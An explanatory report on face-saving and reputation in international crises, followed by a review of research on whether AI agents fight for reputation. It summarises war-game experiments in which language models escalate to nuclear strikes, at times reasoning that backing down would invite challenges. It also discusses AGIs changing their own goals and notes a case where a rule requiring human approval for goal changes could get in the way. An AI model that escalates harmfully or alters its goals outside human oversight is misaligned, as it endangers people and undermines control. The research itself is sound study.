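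Secrecy can make a deal possible even if the terms might leak. In Fearon's example of two states dividing $100, fighting is worth $30 to each, and a compromise that outsiders can see costs each side $25. Each therefore needs at least $55, and no split can satisfy both. If they hide the terms, each needs only $30 plus $25 times the chance of a leak, so some split satisfies both as long as that chance is below 80%. But a leaked secret may do more damage than an open concession, because the leader also looks like a liar. If a leak would cost each side $60, the chance of one has to be below one in three.

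### What the secret cost

Kennedy protected the secret by lying. He told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the trade, and he misled Dwight Eisenhower and Herbert Hoover. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, had urged him to consider a trade, and Kennedy secretly edited a magazine article that accused Stevenson of wanting "a Munich". The article also quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that the two countries had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had blinked. Sorensen removed the trade from Robert Kennedy's diary before its publication in 1969, and admitted this only in 1989.

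The public therefore came to believe that toughness alone had won. Gelb (2012), in *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy*, calls this story the central myth of the Cold War. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, argues that it taught a generation of American policymakers the wrong lessons. A United States Institute of Peace paper cites the military historian Eliot Cohen's argument that overconfidence after the crisis helped lead Kennedy's and Johnson's aides into Vietnam.

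The secret can't explain why those aides favored escalation in Vietnam. Bundy's list of the nine people who knew of the promise includes himself, Rusk and Robert McNamara, who all supported the build-up in 1965. It also includes George Ball, who opposed it. Lyndon Johnson, who had to decide between them, probably didn't know. Washington Monthly reports that Sorensen, when asked who had known, named six people, but not Johnson. Even if Johnson did know, nobody could publicly cite the trade as a precedent for compromise.

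The secrecy also hurt Khrushchev, because he could not reveal what he had gained. His colleagues removed him two years later, and his handling of Cuba was one of their complaints.

### Keeping quiet about an attack

Secrecy can also let a government leave an attack unanswered. From November 1950 until the end of the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought Americans over Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials detected them but said nothing. Washington kept the secret until it declassified many intelligence documents about half a century later, according to a Lawfare review of the political scientist Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*.

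If either government had announced the air battles, American leaders would have faced demands to hit back at the Soviet Union and would have looked weak if they ignored them. Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) that enemies use secrecy to keep a war limited. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that secrecy keeps hawks at home from demanding more and can also signal to the enemy that the intervention will stay small.

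The silence may have kept the Korean War from spreading, but it did not shorten the war. The silence also depended on both governments fearing a larger war, since either could have broken it with a single announcement.

### Yielding to someone else

A mediator can help by making a proposal that neither side could safely make itself. In the earlier example, government B would have accepted an even split of the disputed land, but it refused when A proposed one because the offer made A look exhausted. Suppose a mediator proposes the split without being asked, collects the answers in private and announces a deal only if both accept. If B refuses, it never learns that A agreed.

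B could still take A's acceptance of the mediator's proposal as a sign that A is exhausted. B loses 12 by holding out but gains 30 if A is exhausted, so it should accept if it thinks the chance of exhaustion is below 40%. B initially puts that chance at 30%. If exhausted governments always accept the proposal, B can safely accept too as long as governments that aren't exhausted accept at least 65% of the time.

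A mediator can also make a concession easier to defend at home. In 1977 arbitrators awarded Chile three islands near the Beagle Channel, at the southern end of South America. Argentina's military government rejected the ruling and came close to invading in December 1978. Both governments then accepted mediation by Pope John Paul II, who had authority in two mostly Catholic countries. Their 1984 treaty still gave Chile the islands but limited its rights in the Atlantic. More than 80% of Argentine voters approved the treaty in a referendum. By then Argentina had lost the Falklands War and returned to democracy, so it is hard to know how much the Pope's mediation helped.

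Mediated agreements may not last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, tested the effects of mediation on international crises from 1918 to 2001. He argues that mediation helps the two sides find acceptable terms, but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached alone. The mediator may be using aid or threats to sustain the deal. Suppose a state expects a payoff of 55 from returning to war, while the deal gives it 50 plus aid worth 10. It will keep the peace only until the aid stops.

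Mediated peace might also look fragile because mediators get the hardest cases. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, found that costly conflicts were more likely to be mediated. He also found that states seemed to need less political cover for concessions when a conflict was very costly, perhaps because a public that badly wants a war to end needs less of an excuse.

Mediators who avoid bribes and threats may not do much better. In 2021, after other researchers reanalyzed his data, Beardsley acknowledged in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* that this lighter kind of mediation did less to stabilize peace than he first found. In research on civil wars summarized by Peace Science Digest, a mediator's capability helped most in getting the parties to sign, while credibility helped most in making the peace last. Even a short peace may be worth having. According to The National's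 review of his book *The Mediation Dilemma*, Beardsley thinks mediation can still be better for everyone than escalation.

A court can give leaders a better excuse to concede than a mediator can, because its ruling is binding. Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, argue that leaders go to court when they expect strong opposition at home to a voluntary concession. In territorial disputes, democracies have been more likely than other states to use courts. This fits the argument because voters can remove their leaders, but democracies may also trust courts more.

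Dictators sometimes accept rulings too. Libya fought Chad in the 1980s over the Aouzou Strip, a large area of desert on their border. In February 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded it to Chad, and Libyan troops left within four months. But Argentina's rejection of the Beagle Channel award shows that a ruling doesn't help a government save face if that government won't accept the court's authority.

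### Outcomes that both sides can call a victory

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India said it had destroyed terrorist bases and hit Pakistani airfields. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets, and India later admitted losing some. Each government could therefore present the fighting to its public as a success.

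President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked him for mediating, while India denied that he had mediated and said a Pakistani officer had telephoned to ask for a halt. Amoday (2026), in *Declare first, verify later*, notes that the parties to ceasefires Trump announces sometimes dispute his version of events. Here the dispute was useful because crediting a mediator let Pakistan stop without losing face, while accepting one would have been a concession for India, which has long insisted that outsiders have no role in Kashmir.

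Ambiguity about who won can also make the next crisis more dangerous, because both sides may expect to do well again. India said it had only paused its operation and would treat another terrorist attack as an act of war. That public commitment will make restraint harder next time.

Iran found another way to claim a success in June 2025. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Air defenses stopped 13 of them, and nobody was hurt. Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, so it could tell its public that it had answered in kind. Trump thanked Iran for the notice and, within hours of the attack, announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

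But Trump also called the strike "very weak", and the United States attacked Iran again eight months later. There is no public evidence that Iran's restraint encouraged the second attack, though its leaders may suspect that it did. Strikes can also do more harm than intended, even with advance warning. In January 2020 Iran warned Iraq before firing missiles at American troops there. Nobody died, but more than 100 troops suffered brain injuries.

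The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 was also vague enough for both to claim victory, but they soon disagreed about its meaning. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces the text, in which Iran promised to arrange safe passage for commercial ships "using its best efforts", free of charge for 60 days. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) explains that Iran took this as recognition of its right to manage the whole strait. The United States and the Gulf states thought it only required Iran to let ships through. In July Iran fired on ships that it said were using an unapproved route, and Washington revoked a license for Iranian oil sales.

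Vague wording doesn't explain every disagreement. The memorandum was fairly clear that Iran's frozen money could go to anyone its central bank chose, but on 22 June Vice President JD Vance said that the United States and Qatar would control the money and that it could pay for American corn, soy and wheat. He may have meant this for American voters, but Iranian officials heard it too, and one replied that Iran alone would decide.

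The two sides might not have been able to sign a clearer memorandum. Mohanad Hage Ali, an analyst at the Carnegie Middle East Center, said its vagueness reflected how difficult the issues were. *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) reports that even before the signing, many analysts expected the deal to collapse. It lasted about three weeks, during which the two sides had to agree separately to stop a round of attacks (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*).

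### Yielding together, or on principle

The memorandum also tried to make the concessions simultaneous, so that neither side had to give way first. The United States was to begin lifting its naval blockade at once and finish within 30 days, letting more ships through in proportion to the traffic that Iran restored in the strait. Small matching steps also limit the damage from cheating. If two sides exchange concessions worth 100 each in ten equal steps, a side that gets nothing back for its first step loses 10 instead of 100.

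But under the memorandum, talks on a final deal could continue only while both sides kept carrying out five of its paragraphs, including those on the strait, oil sales and frozen funds. A dispute over any of the five could therefore block progress on everything else.

A government can also justify yielding with a principle that applies to few other disputes. Britain fought for the Falklands in 1982, and two years later it agreed to hand Hong Kong to China. Its lease on about nine-tenths of Hong Kong's land was due to expire in 1997. Britain had no lease on the Falklands or Gibraltar, so Argentina and Spain could not easily treat the handover as a precedent. The lease principle did not fully cover Hong Kong, because Britain held the rest of the territory permanently. But China was also far too strong for Britain to fight there, which gave observers another reason not to draw conclusions about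 the Falklands from the handover.

The earlier border-post example shows how much a limited principle can be worth. The state can spend 30 to keep a post worth 5. It then faces ten later disputes and loses 10 in each one where a rival challenges it. Suppose the chance of each challenge is 20% if the state fights, 50% if it simply retreats, and 35% if rivals learn nothing about its resolve. Now suppose it justifies its retreat with a principle that applies to only two of the ten disputes.

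| Choice | Expected later challenges | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for the post | 2 | 45 |
| Retreat without giving a reason | 5 | 50 |
| Retreat on the limited principle | 3.8 | 38 |

A state does better to fight than to retreat without giving a reason, but it does best to retreat on the principle. This works only if rivals believe the principle was the real reason. If they think the state invented the principle to excuse its retreat, they will challenge the state as often as if it had given no reason.

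### When the other side wants the humiliation to be seen

These methods all require some cooperation from the rival, who may prefer a public surrender. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. Austria-Hungary had written a declaration condemning propaganda against the empire, and it demanded that the Serbian government print it on the front page of its official journal. Serbia agreed to print it with small changes and accepted most of the other demands. The Austrian ambassador broke off relations almost as soon as he received the reply, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

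A government that boasts about its pressure can have a similar effect without intending it. In early December 2026, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, responding to American claims that the blockade would soon force Iran to make concessions, said it would "only make us more determined to defend Iran's dignity". After such claims, even a concession Iran wanted to make for its own reasons would look forced. The two governments were holding indirect talks in November, according to CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026), but a mediator can do little to help Iran save face if Washington presents the result as proof that the blockade worked.

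## Would AI agents without pride still have reason to fight for reputation?

An official who promises to defend his country's dignity may be protecting its bargaining position, his own pride, or both. An AI agent, an AI system that chooses actions toward a goal over many steps, may care only about the bargaining position. It can pursue a goal without intrinsic motives such as pride, shame and honor. It can still have an instrumental motive to fight for its reputation if it expects more disputes with rivals who will judge it by its record.

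### An agent that wants only its reward

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy supplies and rewards it only for keeping total costs down. A supplier adds a $100 surcharge that the contract doesn't allow. The agent can pay it, or spend $300 in fees and delays to contest it and win. The agent expects 20 later contracts with suppliers who will hear what it did. If it pays, each of those contracts has a 40% chance of including a surcharge that costs it $100. If it contests, that chance is 10%.

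Paying leads to an expected loss of $900 ($100 now and $800 later), while contesting leads to a loss of $500 ($300 now and $200 later). An agent with no pride will therefore spend $300 to avoid a $100 charge. This result depends on four conditions.

**Lasting identity.** If the company gives the agent a new name for every contract and suppliers can't link the names, no later supplier will know what it did. Contesting then saves only the $100, so the agent should pay.

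The same is true if the dispute is kept confidential from observers and this supplier won't be back. If the supplier will return, confidentiality doesn't help much, because the supplier will remember the dispute.

**Hidden resolve.** If suppliers can read the agent's decision rule and verify that the agent follows it, they learn nothing more about its resolve from watching it fight. The company then has a reason to choose a tough rule, since suppliers won't try a surcharge if they believe the agent will fight it.

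When disputes repeat, contesting one prevents an average loss of $30 per later contract, so it is worthwhile only if the agent expects at least seven more contracts. If the company bases the agent's reward on each purchase separately, the agent has no reason to lose $300 today for the sake of later purchases, even if the company would want it to.

### Many copies, one reputation

A supplier who sees one copy of an AI agent give way might reasonably expect the other copies to do the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training an advanced system over millions of copies. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites an index of AI agents in which most products ran on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

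If so, much more could depend on each dispute, though this is an inference from the models of reputation and researchers haven't observed it. Suppose the company runs 50 copies of its buying agent, each with 20 contracts ahead. One dispute could now affect 1,000 contracts and prevent $30,000 in surcharges instead of $600, so the company could sensibly spend thousands of dollars contesting a $100 charge. If the copies belonged to 50 different companies, each company would gain only $600 and would prefer to let another do the fighting.

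Similarity between agents could also prevent fights. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning in which an agent expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice it does. If the agent acts aggressively, the copy probably will too, so the agent has a reason to hold back.

### Names that cost nothing to replace

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation systems designed for people don't fit AI agents. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and a memory, and its owner can change any of these without changing the agent's name. An owner can also drop a name with a bad record and start again under a new one, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. A person has only one body, so people can't escape their records as easily.

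The paper is mainly about whether to trust an agent with a task, but its argument also applies to resolve. An agent that can change its name freely has less to lose by yielding. But if the owner of an agent known for firmness replaces its model, suppliers have a reason to test the agent again, and the new version has a reason to fight.

Hu and colleagues also argue that penalties can't deter an agent that doesn't suffer and whose model stops learning once training ends. This is a weaker objection to the instrumental motive, because the buying agent only has to predict that suppliers will add more surcharges if it loses its reputation. It can do that without feeling the loss or learning from it, and the suppliers can keep the record for it.

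A company that trades under its own name also gives its agents a lasting identity, whichever model they run on. Hu and colleagues accept that owners can currently bear the consequences of their agents' actions, but they expect this to become harder as agents delegate to other agents or run with no owner at all. They suggest cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change would reset its reputation. That would make the agent's record more informative, but it could also give the agent more reason to fight for it.

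### Where pride could come back in

Most current agents run on language models trained on huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about honor and revenge. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers might make agents less vengeful by changing this training data. But a model that writes about honor won't necessarily give anything up for it, so its words are even weaker evidence of a motive than a president's speeches.

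Competition during training could have a similar effect. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with abilities about as broad as people's or beyond them. If developers keep whichever agents do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by hurting an opponent even if it also does some harm to itself. This kind of selection favors spite, much as evolution may have done in animals.

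An agent might adopt something like pride on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI might change its own goals to get better at bargaining, making threats or resisting blackmail. This would work only if other agents could see at least part of the new goals. As noted earlier, pride can be useful in a similar way, because it makes threats automatic.

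An agent without pride can also end up fighting for reputation because its owner is proud. An executive who feels insulted can order an agent to contest every charge whatever the expense, and a president whose own standing is at risk can give similar orders to an agent that conducts a negotiation. The agent will then act as if it were proud, and replacing it with a calmer one won't remove the owner's motive.

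### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton asks why capable AGIs would ever fight when another outcome would be better for all of them. Fearon gives two explanations, private information and distrust, and Clifton adds a third, failure to coordinate on one of several possible deals. Preferences such as spite make all three more dangerous because they narrow the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting.

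AGIs might have remedies that governments lack. Each could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the two sides need to strike a bargain. An agent could then reveal its chance of winning a war without revealing the secret weapon behind that chance, and the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting.

Clifton gives several reasons why this might not happen. Designing a more transparent system takes time, which an agent in a close race may not want to spend. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other. A very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarize, so a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. Partial progress could even make matters worse, since an agent may make more threats if its threats become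 more believable.

Hammond and colleagues treat reputation mostly as helpful, because agents that can't build one may miss deals that would benefit both sides. This reasoning fits a reputation for keeping promises better than a reputation for resolve, which can also give an agent a reason to refuse a deal.

Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, leaves reputation out of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In his model, only two agents interact at a time, their commitments are fully believable, and neither has private information. Each chooses a "program", a rule for bargaining that can depend on the other agent's program. They can still commit to incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of the same resource. So AI agents could fight even if nobody else was watching and neither needed to prove its resolve. A program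 can also depend on whether third parties are watching, which is one way a larger version of the model could include reputation.

### Proving resolve in advance

If suppliers could verify that the buying agent is committed to contesting every improper charge, the agent wouldn't have to contest one to convince them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that contracts sustained cooperation among language models much better than records of past behavior did. But suppliers would need to verify the agent that is running, not just a document describing it, and Hammond and colleagues note that much of the research on such commitments is still theoretical.

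AI agents can also end up in conflict by making incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, each side gets only 10 if both demand 60, and each thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will settle for 40. Each then expects an average of 45 from demanding 60 but only 40 from demanding 40, so both demand 60 and get 10.

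In DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, an agent called Bob might not wait to see his rival Alice's commitment before making his own. She may have written her program to demand more if he looks at it first, because looking suggests that he is willing to adapt. Bob has the same problem if he promises to lower his demand whenever the two conflict. In Abreu and Gul's bargaining model, offering a compromise is dangerous for much the same reason.

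Two agents can end up in conflict even if both want to be fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AGIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One may make a request it considers reasonable, and the other may punish it as an attack.

A long record of past behavior might not prevent such mistakes. DiGiovanni points out that an agent's earlier disputes may have involved much lower stakes, and that its beliefs about others will have changed since. If he is right, rivals can't learn much about how an agent will act in a major dispute from how it acted in minor ones, so the agent would gain less by fighting over small things.

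### Making the threat harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with another Alice and Bob. Alice threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Before she does, Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads.

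Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Her threat is as likely to work as before, and carrying it out still costs her $100. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed. Both sides can stay as firm as before, so neither has to give up a reputation for resolve.

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. If it cares equally about both threats, she also has no particular reason to switch to the harmless one, so DiGiovanni's version makes the agent care slightly more about that one. Oesterheld and colleagues got language models to respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way. One of their methods has the model translate the harmless threat into the ordinary one and then answer that.

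Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with. Another is for agents to bargain as usual but, if they fail to agree, accept the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that make their normal demands and move to an outcome better for both only if those demands are incompatible.

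*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. Each of two players can dare or swerve, and the second can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never choose it on his own. Before playing, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and that a fixed rule will turn what they wrote into real actions and payments.

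| Choices | Payoffs in the real game (first, second) | Payoffs in the paper game (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player dares on paper and the second swerves, the second actually concedes and the first gives him 3 of the 8. If both dare on paper, they draw lots and actually crash only 5 times in 12. Every payoff in the paper game is half the payoff in the real game plus 2.5, so the players should make the same choices as before, and they don't have to agree on who would have backed down.

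Reputation could upset this arrangement. Suppose outsiders gave a player as much credit for daring on paper as for daring in reality, and that this credit was worth 6 to him in later disputes. In the real game, a player who expected his opponent to dare would still swerve, because swerving is worth 1 and daring is worth −3 even with the credit. In the paper game he would dare, because daring is worth 4 with the credit and swerving is worth only 3. Both players would then always dare in the paper game. To keep their choices the same as in the real game, they would also have to halve the value of the reputation, which they can't do if it depends on outsiders.

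DiGiovanni raises the related worry that agents may demand more once they know a clash will do less harm. A rival will therefore want proof that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the rival joins the arrangement. Two agents could also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over.

Developers could rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its goals without human approval. This is usually a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal during a war in which it could no longer reach a human to approve the change.

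## Do AI agents escalate to protect their reputations in experiments?

AI agents have escalated in several experiments, and language models sometimes give their reputation as the reason. But researchers have often asked the models to play leaders who worry about looking weak, so the reason may come from the instructions. Changing one condition, such as the number of rounds left, gives better evidence than the models' explanations do.

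### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) compete in pairs, playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that he modeled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

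On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move (its signal) and separately chose what to do (its action). Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each model could see whether its opponent's last five actions had matched the opponent's signals. Nuclear-level moves had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move learned that the escalation was accidental.

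In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, mostly against military targets. An all-out nuclear attack happened three times, twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's move more extreme and once because Gemini chose it. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest thing any model did was send its forces back to where they had started, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

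Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats, and found that opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. They de-escalated after 18% of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. In *Shall we play a game?*, a short article about the study, Payne (2026) instead gives 25% as the rate for tactical nuclear use. Opponents might have de-escalated even less often after conventional attacks, so these percentages don't prove that nuclear threats had no effect.

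Some of the models' private reasoning resembled US officials' reasoning about Vietnam in 1965. In the game between two copies of Claude, one wrote on turn 5 that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

The models also judged each other by past conduct. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents learned to believe these signals, escalated, and beat it in all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight, partly because opponents still expected restraint. On the turn when GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes, Gemini predicted that it would use only conventional forces.

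### What the instructions contributed

Payne's simulation contained only two states, and no game affected the next, so a model could gain nothing by impressing anyone except its opponent. The idea that others were watching came from the instructions. In the scenario Claude was playing, Payne told the declining power that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally". In another scenario, he told the models that four regional partners were watching and would defect to the rival if their leader appeared weak.

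The models also played assigned characters. One leader cared most about credibility, avoiding war and keeping his alliances together, and the other about prestige, ideology and his own legacy. Payne described the second leader as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played him, it wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado". Each model also had to rate its opponent's credibility before every move, so the models' many references to credibility don't show that they raised the subject unprompted.

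The rules gave the models good reason to avoid the eight conceding options even if they cared only about winning, not their reputations. On each turn, territory generally went to the side that had taken the more extreme action. A large enough lead won the game, and a ceasefire could not end it.

But models with the same instructions behaved very differently. The table shows three games from the scenario with the watching partners.

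| Players | Most extreme action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" | 40 turns |

Payne also had each model play both leaders, and each model kept much the same style in both roles. The argument from reputation came from the instructions, but the models differed in how far they acted on it.

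The games with deadlines are evidence against reputation as the main motive. A reputation is less useful when few turns remain, so a model that escalated to build one should have escalated less toward the end. GPT-5.2 escalated more. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, while in a typical game with one it threatened the enemy's cities. It more likely escalated because it was about to lose everything, since whoever held more territory at the deadline won. Payne notes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, since those with deadlines also described different crises.

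He also suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats may escalate faster. His example is the game between two copies of Claude, in which nuclear weapons were first used on turn 4 and play ended on turn 7. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Some were like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In these, cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Payne's findings therefore describe only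 the three models he tested, and 21 games is a small number even for those. He has published his code, so other researchers can rerun the games with newer models. They could also remove the warnings about backing down, which would most directly test how much the instructions matter.

### A benchmark of single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports how eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered questions about 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, a state in a crisis had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

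The models looked much more restrained than in Payne's games. They chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers to the crisis questions, though they threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. This is partly because a game contains many decisions, and one nuclear strike is enough for the whole game to count as including nuclear use. But if two players each used nuclear weapons on 2% of their turns, only about half of 16-turn games would include nuclear use, whereas 95% of Payne's games did.

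The benchmark has no opponent who responds, no territory to win and no record of earlier conduct. Any of these could explain the remaining difference, so the comparison doesn't show that reputation made Payne's models more aggressive.

The assigned role made a large difference. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, but in about 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy between nuclear states. Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

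The models often gave different answers when only the order of the options changed. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. So a single transcript in which a model explains why it must stand firm doesn't reliably show what it would do if the same crisis started again.

### When the first attack ends the game

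Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game with no countries or leaders. In each round, two agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best result for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then both attacking, and finally doing nothing while being attacked. He ran 320 games with four models, 80 for each version.

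| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents who did not know how long the game would last | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who knew it would last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who could send public messages | 42.5% |

A reputation for resolve can't explain these attacks, because the first attack ended the game, leaving no later rounds in which a reputation could matter. The payoffs explain them better. In any single round, an agent does better by attacking, whatever the other agent does. Peace is worth keeping only if the agent expects enough later rounds, and many agents weren't willing to risk waiting for them. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round. GPT-5 wrote in one game that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff.

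In the version with a known end, Chupilkin's agents reasoned backward as in Selten's chain store game, but the reasoning led to attack instead of yielding. They predicted an attack in round ten, which made peace in round nine pointless, and so on back to the first round, when three-quarters of these games ended.

A reputation for restraint may have helped to keep the peace when the agents could send messages. A promise to do nothing wasn't binding, but some agents that had kept theirs for several rounds pointed to their record. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance. The models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but when it knew how long its games would last, all of them ended in an attack.

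### Sunk costs and assigned identities

A model might also keep going because of what it has already spent. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran four experiments based on Staw's exercise about investing in a company's divisions, with 6,500 trials in total, all using OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first experiment, the model had to split $20 million, the same amount as Staw's students, after an earlier investment had gone badly.

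| Who made the earlier investment | Given to the failing division by Staw's students | Given by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The same decision maker | About $13 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | About $9 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved money away from the failing division, and moved slightly more when it had made the bad choice itself. Sunk costs evidently had little effect on its decision here. It may also have recognized a well-known exercise from its training data, in which case it might do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

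In another experiment, two copies of the model discussed the investment before deciding. Barkett and colleagues report that the copies escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals, but in 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the average share for one of the divisions as 46.2% in one group, 99.2% in the other and 48.7% overall. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%.

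In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, had stock options tied to it, feared for his job and reputation, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave this division 69% of a $50 million budget. Role-play explains this better than sunk costs do, since the same model had dropped failing divisions when it wasn't playing such a character. But Barkett and colleagues did not test a neutral executive for comparison, so they can't say which part of the story mattered. The stock options alone gave the character a financial reason to support the division.

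### People bidding against machines

In Ferraz and Houf's live dollar auctions, each person played 30 rounds against the same opponent, bidding for 100 points each round. The opponent was either another person or an AI bidder that had learned to imitate people or to maximize its profit. The researchers separately varied what they told people about the opponent, without lying, so they could estimate the effect of the description apart from the effect of how the opponent played.

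The median price rose by 6.7% of the prize when people read that their opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8% when they read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally. Calling the opponent just "an AI" made no detectable difference.

Reputation is a possible explanation. Thirty rounds give a player time to profit from looking stubborn, and a person may seem easier to intimidate than an optimizing machine. People who read that they might face a human also raised their bids more often when already ahead, possibly to show determination, but they did not respond more often when behind.

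But a player who bids high to build a reputation should do so less as the last round approaches, and the effect of the descriptions showed no clear pattern from round to round. The speed of an opponent's bid also made no detectable difference to whether people continued, so they didn't seem to treat fast bidding as a sign of resolve. Ferraz and Houf suggest that people may be more competitive when their opponent might be human, and may think it futile to try to outlast an optimizing machine. The descriptions clearly affected how people bid, but the experiment doesn't show why.

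Both players made a profit in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI. Two people sometimes reached a truce in which they took turns winning at low prices. The AI bidders rarely did, probably because they were trained on 206 human pairs, of which only 28 ended with both players making a profit. They also did not adapt to the person they faced, so nobody could gain by teaching them to expect stubbornness or cooperation.

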